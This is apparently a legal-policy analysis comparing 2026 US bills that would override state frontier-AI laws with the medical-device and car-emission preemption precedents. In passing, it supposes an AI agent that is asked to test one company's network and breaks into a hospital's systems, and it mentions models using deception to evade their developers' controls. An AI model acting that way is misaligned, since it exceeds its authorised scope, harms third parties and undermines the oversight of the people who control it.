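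The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months. Some delay is hard to avoid. Bullock argued in July that a government cannot build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. But frontier models change a lot in 18 months, and the emergency power would be of limited use until evaluators were in place to find the danger.

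The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to test the company's network, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital has no contract with the developer, and under ordinary negligence law it would have to show that someone had been careless. The bill would give it a claim against the developer based on what the model did, which would help most when nobody can explain why the model acted as it did.

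Injury suits depend mostly on state law, so a bill that preserves stronger state laws should also preserve those suits, though naming the suits explicitly would be safer.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the weeks between the election and the handover to push through their preferred bill. One candidate was a bill that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was reportedly negotiating with Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, though the two seemed far from a deal. Another was the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

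The election gave Democrats less reason to accept an override of state law. Trahan accepted one in June to win Republican support, when Republicans controlled which bills reached a vote. Democrats will control that from January. The election does not explain everything, however. Democrats had already put forward a range of proposals by early October, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act, had said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

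In most cases, a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but noted that President Trump would have to sign it. Trump has called for "one Federal Standard", so an override could return as a condition of his signature. Democrats would then have to decide whether to accept something like the July bill's narrow list of subjects or keep the state laws and wait.

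None of these texts has become law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so supporters of H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act will have to reintroduce them. Trahan has said she is still talking with Obernolte, whose name is not on the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released the draft text about two weeks later. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three December bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

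## What the device and car cases share and where AI differs

Congress wrote the device and car clauses after a few states had begun to regulate those industries, as a few states now have with frontier AI. The table compares the two statutes with two AI bills that would pair an override of state law with federal duties: the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act and the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

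| | Medical devices (1976) | Car emissions (1967) | June 2026 AI draft | July 2026 AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What replaces state law | FDA requirements for the device | EPA standards for new cars | Duties on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | The same three duties |
| Route for a stricter state | The FDA "may" grant an exemption; it did so only for hearing aids, and none remain | The EPA "shall" grant California a waiver, with three exceptions; other states may copy California | None, but the override expires after three years | None on those three subjects, with no expiration date |
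| Injury suits | Mostly blocked after premarket approval, mostly allowed after 510(k) clearance | Not mentioned; some fraud suits by buyers go ahead | Explicitly allowed | Allowed under general law, but not named |
| Who else may enforce | Patients, through parallel claims | California and the states that copy it; in some courts, any state or county once a car is in use | State attorneys general | State attorneys general, unless the U.S. attorney general has already sued |
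| If the federal rule lapses | States could probably regulate again | States probably still could not | The override would probably last until it expired | The override would probably last indefinitely |

The 2025 moratorium would have left the first row empty. The three bills of December 2026 would let stronger state laws stand.

The last row depends on whether a bill ties its override to the federal duties, a detail few people notice when the bill passes. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the FRONTIER Act, points out that this bill does not. A developer might persuade a court that forcing it to publish safety information violates the First Amendment, as technology companies have argued against state internet laws. Courts usually strike down only the invalid part of a statute, so the override could stay in force after the duties that justified it are gone. States that want to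 limit greenhouse gases from cars have faced a similar problem since the EPA repealed its own limits.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) likens the June draft to the Clean Air Act because both give states a share of enforcement and so avoid a single point of failure. The comparison only partly holds, because California writes its own standards and tests cars itself under the Clean Air Act, while the draft would have state attorneys general enforce federal rules. The attorneys general could at least choose to receive developers' incident reports and audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, whereas the counties that sued Volkswagen had only what the company had already admitted.

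### One state law under four clauses

Suppose Congress enacts the June draft's three duties, which would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within 15 days, and hire a licensed auditor to examine them at least twice a year. Suppose also that a state already requires a published framework, a 15-day report to a state agency, and a yearly outside audit. A resident of that state, hurt when an attacker uses a model to sabotage a water plant, sues the developer for releasing the model with weak safeguards.

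Whether the state's rules and the suit survive depends on which preemption clause Congress attaches. In the table, "uncertain" marks a result where a court could easily rule the other way.

| | Device wording | Section 209(a) wording | June draft | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Yes, if it matches the federal duty | Probably not (uncertain) | No | Yes |
| 15-day incident report | Uncertain | Probably, for incidents after release (uncertain) | Probably, for incidents after release (uncertain) | Yes |
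| Outside audit | No | Probably not (uncertain) | Probably not | Yes |
| Injury suit | Probably, while no agency approves models (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) | Yes | Yes |

A clause with the device wording would bar state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. California's framework duty might well match the federal one, because the June draft took some of its text almost word for word from California's law, according to Bullock. The incident report is harder to call because, although the deadline is the same, a court could treat a second filing with a second agency as an addition.

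The state would probably lose any reporting duty that goes beyond the federal definition of an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition, unlike those in the state laws, omits cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Under the device wording, no state could require developers to report such cases, and the federal government would not require it either. The yearly audit requirement would also be preempted, because it adds an extra audit by a different auditor.

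The injury suit would probably survive, as Lora Lohr's suit over her pacemaker lead did, because no federal agency would have approved the model or fixed its design. The developer would have written its own framework. But if Congress later required approval before release and left the preemption clause unchanged, developers could cite *Riegel*, and injured people could lose most of their suits without Congress ever having voted on whether to bar them.

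If Section 209(a) of the Clean Air Act, the car clause, were adapted to AI, it would bar any state "standard relating to the control of" catastrophic risk from new models. The framework and audit requirements would probably be preempted, because in 2004 the Supreme Court applied the word "standard" to rules about which vehicles fleet operators could buy, though a duty to publish a plan may not count as a standard. The section also forbids states to require an inspection or approval before a new car's first sale, so the AI version would rule out any audit that a developer had to pass before release.

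The word "new" is harder to apply to AI models than to cars. A car stops being new when it reaches its first buyer, and states may regulate it from then on. Most frontier developers keep the model on their own computers, sell access to it and go on changing it. A court might treat release as the first sale, which would preserve states' power to require reports of later incidents, or it might decide that a model under constant revision is always new. Models that anyone can download fit the car pattern better.

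The suit would have a good chance because the Court has treated damages as a state "requirement" but has been slower to treat them as a "standard". In *Geier*, a clause about safety standards did not cover injury suits, though partly because a savings clause preserved them.

Section 209 also includes a waiver. If Congress gave a similar waiver to the first state with a frontier law in force, only California would qualify, and other states could copy its rules but not add to them. Illinois would lose its audit requirement, because California has none.

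The June draft's definition of development would remove the framework duty and most of the audit, but the draft's savings clause for activities after deployment would probably save the duty to report later incidents. The suit is the safest of the four because the draft preserves common-law remedies, which Trahan's office says include product liability claims.

The suit would be less secure under the July bill, which relies on a savings clause for "generally applicable" laws. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little case law on what that phrase would mean for AI and expected no clear answer for some years.

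Under a **federal floor**, all four would survive, and the developer would file two reports on each incident and undergo three audits a year. Some of that duplication could end without any override, because the three existing frontier laws already allow some federal rules to stand in for their own. Implied preemption would still apply, so if federal officials ordered a developer to keep a security flaw secret, a state could not make the developer publish it.

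### Three arguments from the precedents

Thomason and colleagues, who include former congressman Larry Bucshon and former FDA medical officer Brian Miller, want Congress to repeat the 1976 override for AI, but only in health care. They object that state laws on "high risk" AI are broad enough to cover medical devices, and that many of these laws and bills would require hospitals to let patients opt out of AI tools. They argue that a device is equally safe in every state, so one regulator should judge it, just as the country needs one rule about which side of the road to drive on. Under their proposal, states would still control how doctors use the device, and the FDA would offer new routes to market, including a software route that relies on monitoring after sale.

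Medical AI is the best case for copying the device statute, because the FDA already has the staff and legal power to review such products. The history is less helpful to the proposal, because few states had anything like California's approval system before 1976. Thomason and colleagues describe their override as creating a "floor" for safety, although the wording they take from 1976 sets a ceiling. They correctly write that this wording does not explicitly preempt injury suits, but after *Riegel* and *Durnell*, a Congress that used the same words would probably bar many suits over approved products.

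Thomason and colleagues would pair the override with better federal oversight. The 1976 device law overrode state rules at once, but the FDA left some types of high-risk device without full review for more than three decades. Thomason and colleagues also acknowledge that many AI tools in hospitals are not legally devices. Overriding all state law on health AI would therefore leave those tools with no safety regulator unless Congress first gave the FDA power over them.

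The number of state laws is a poor measure of how much they conflict. Thomason and colleagues report that states enacted 113 AI bills in 2024. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a similar count of 107. In their breakdown, twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, sixteen set up bodies to study AI in government and society, and only Colorado passed a broad law with heavy duties for developers.

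Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore saw no need in 2025 to override everything, and suggested that Congress might start with transparency rules for developers. They think the best time for an override is after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. When the concern is a single state's law, they consider whether it is unusual, flawed and has a real chance of becoming the national standard. Vermont's label for genetically modified food met all three conditions. Colorado's AI law arguably met the first two, but other states had declined to follow it.

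Events since then mostly support them. Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one. Three states passed frontier safety laws, but the laws are similar enough that one framework should satisfy all three.

The claim that Congress can adjust the division of power over time needs a qualification. Congress did adjust it for cars in 1977 and 1990, and it quickly replaced Vermont's food label, but it has left *Riegel* in place for eighteen years. An industry that dislikes a state rule has lobbyists and a clear interest in changing it. A ban on lawsuits hurts future patients, most of whom don't yet know they will be injured. Congress is therefore more likely to widen an override that proves too narrow than to shrink one that proves too broad.

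Hung (2026), a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, proposes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that Congress set baselines that states may exceed. The idea comes from section 110 of the Clean Air Act, under which states write their own plans to meet federal air quality limits. Hung would also let states use waivers to test new safeguards, as they do in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes that states run with federal money. The federal government could also publish voluntary benchmarks and reward states that adopt them, much as it does with highway safety grants.

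Section 110 of the Clean Air Act is a poor model for frontier AI. It leaves states free to regulate factories, which stay where they are. But companies sell new cars nationwide, and the same act bars every state except California from setting its own emission standards for them. A frontier model is more like a car than a factory. Hung's approach suits uses of AI such as facial recognition, which Boston and Phoenix may want to treat differently, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is equally dangerous in both cities.

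The FDA refused most of the waivers Massachusetts requested. The EPA has usually granted California's requests, but it reversed its position on greenhouse gases each time the presidency changed parties. Hung likes waivers because they are provisional and open to revision, but that also makes it hard for companies to plan products years ahead.

Hung also expects courts to be skeptical of an override with no federal replacement, and cites *Wyeth v. Levine*, the suit over a drug's warning label. But that case involved a statute with no preemption clause for prescription drugs, whereas the 2025 moratorium was explicit. *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), which Hung also cites, is a better guide. The Supreme Court let Arizona revoke the licenses of employers who knowingly hired unauthorized workers, because a savings clause in federal immigration law preserved state sanctions "through licensing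 and similar laws".

Hung argues more broadly that states learn by experiment. The Washington think tank CSIS found in *Toward a Federal Framework* that the most ambitious state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. States have therefore tested only some of their proposed ideas so far.

### No federal approval and no unit of risk

The FDA reviews the riskiest devices and the EPA certifies every new car model before sale, but no statute requires federal approval of a frontier model. The Commerce Department nonetheless forced a model off the market in June 2026, and Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Because this practice is informal, a later administration can drop it, and companies and states have no published standard to check it against.

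This difference weakens the case for override the most. The Supreme Court protected approved devices because the FDA had reviewed them, and it let suits proceed over devices that the FDA had only cleared. The 2026 bills did the opposite. The June and July bills would have overridden state laws without requiring approval before release, while the MONITOR Act would require approval and leave stronger state laws in place.

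The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of a gap if Congress displaces state laws before the federal substitute works. Nobody has yet built the evaluation methods, the measures of loss of control or the corps of certified assessors that a federal system would need, and the institute expects building them to take years. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the FRONTIER Act but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until the federal replacements are ready, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. As Bullock argues, the time needed to build expertise is a good reason to pass federal duties soon, and the June draft would have greatly increased CAISI's $15 million annual budget. But Congress can pass those duties and increase that budget without ending state laws on the same day.

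Car regulators could also set a limit in grams per mile and test any car against it. The arrangement with California relies on such numbers, because the EPA can ask whether the state's standards are at least as protective as its own, and other states can adopt identical ones. Private researchers could show that Volkswagen's diesels exceeded the limit on the road. AI has no equivalent measure. The state laws rely on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. They also define a catastrophe by its casualties and damage, but nobody can measure how likely a particular model is to cause one.

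Without a common unit of measurement, a waiver like the one for car emissions would be hard to run, because federal officials would have no agreed way to decide whether a state's rule was stricter. States would also struggle to show that their extra rules do any good, which is why Massachusetts failed. Both points count against giving states a California-style role. However, a developer can follow several states' disclosure rules with a single model, whereas different emission limits can force a carmaker to build different engines, so the main cost that led Congress to act in 1967 is missing. That cost would appear if states began to set different limits on training or on what a model can do. The case for federal override would then be stronger for AI than it was for cars, because training a separate model for one state would be far more expensive than fitting a different exhaust system.

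### Speed and the size of the harm

Mass litigation over a device typically lasts about seven years, and companies filed fewer applications to sell new devices of that type until it ended. Developers of frontier models usually replace their leading model within months, and Out of Control puts the number of significant new models at dozens a year. A verdict would come long after the developer had retired the model.

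Nobody has studied whether lawsuits would slow new AI models as they slowed new devices. A seven-year pause in releases is hard to imagine because it would put a developer out of business. Lawsuits might instead make companies cautious about particular features. The device evidence therefore gives only weak support for blocking lawsuits over AI. But lawsuits that take seven years are slow to reveal a danger, which makes rules that apply before release more valuable.

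The speed of AI development also makes a long override risky. Three years is a short time for a car program but spans several generations of AI models. A waiver system would have to work much faster than the EPA, which once took six years to let California require equipment that detects faulty emission controls. But speed could favor an override if states began to require their own approval before release. A six-month delay might use up much of a model's commercial life, and developers would have a stronger complaint than carmakers ever did.

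The worst harms from AI could also exceed what any developer can pay. The largest developers are far richer than the utility in Shavell's example, but a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars. Suppose a model could contribute to a $2 trillion disaster and its developer has $100 billion. A safeguard that cut the chance of the disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the public's expected loss by $2 billion but the developer's by only $100 million.

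Lawsuits alone therefore cannot make a developer careful enough about such risks. This strengthens the case for setting safety rules in advance, and for making them federal, since the losses would cross state lines. It strengthens the case for overriding state laws only if the federal rules are at least as good as the ones they replace. The June draft would have displaced state safety laws and kept injury suits, which would do least against the catastrophic harms that those laws address. The limits of lawsuits are not a reason to block them, since they still work for harms that a company can pay for. Rogers's device study found the largest safety gains among companies with the most to lose in court.

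### Few developers and untested states

Before the 1976 statute, the FDA counted about 8,000 devices from 1,100 manufacturers, according to Thomason and colleagues. Many of these companies were small, and fifty sets of rules could have kept some of them out of the market. By contrast, only a few companies train frontier models. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's frontier duties would not apply to most companies that merely use AI, and the state frontier laws apply their heaviest duties only to large developers. Large developers can afford to file similar reports in three states, so the usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for AI than it was for devices.

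The complaint is stronger against state laws that cover small developers. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to summarize their training data, and Trahan's office cited that as a reason to preempt it. Software built on top of models is a still larger group. Out of Control estimates that hundreds of thousands of new systems appear each year. Uniform rules could save the companies that build this software more money. But their products often serve markets that states already know how to regulate, such as hiring and insurance, so the case for override is not clearly stronger there.

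Having few developers makes federal supervision more practical, since a small expert staff could follow all of them. It also makes relying on one regulator riskier, because an agency that deals with the same few companies every week may come to see safety as they do. A state that can still investigate gives some protection against that.

Whether states could do the job is unknown. None of the three frontier laws requires state employees to test a model. Virginia has only told officials to study whether independent verification would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock doubts that Illinois could run a demanding audit program for technology companies based elsewhere, or that New York's Department of Financial Services could regulate developers as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

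These doubts strengthen the case for a federal regulator. They also weaken the case for giving any state the role in AI that California has in car emissions, because California had engineers, a laboratory and a large budget for air quality. They are a weaker argument for federal override, because a state has little reason to hire experts for work it is not allowed to do. California had been limiting pollution from cars for six years when Congress decided in 1967 to let it continue, while its frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year.
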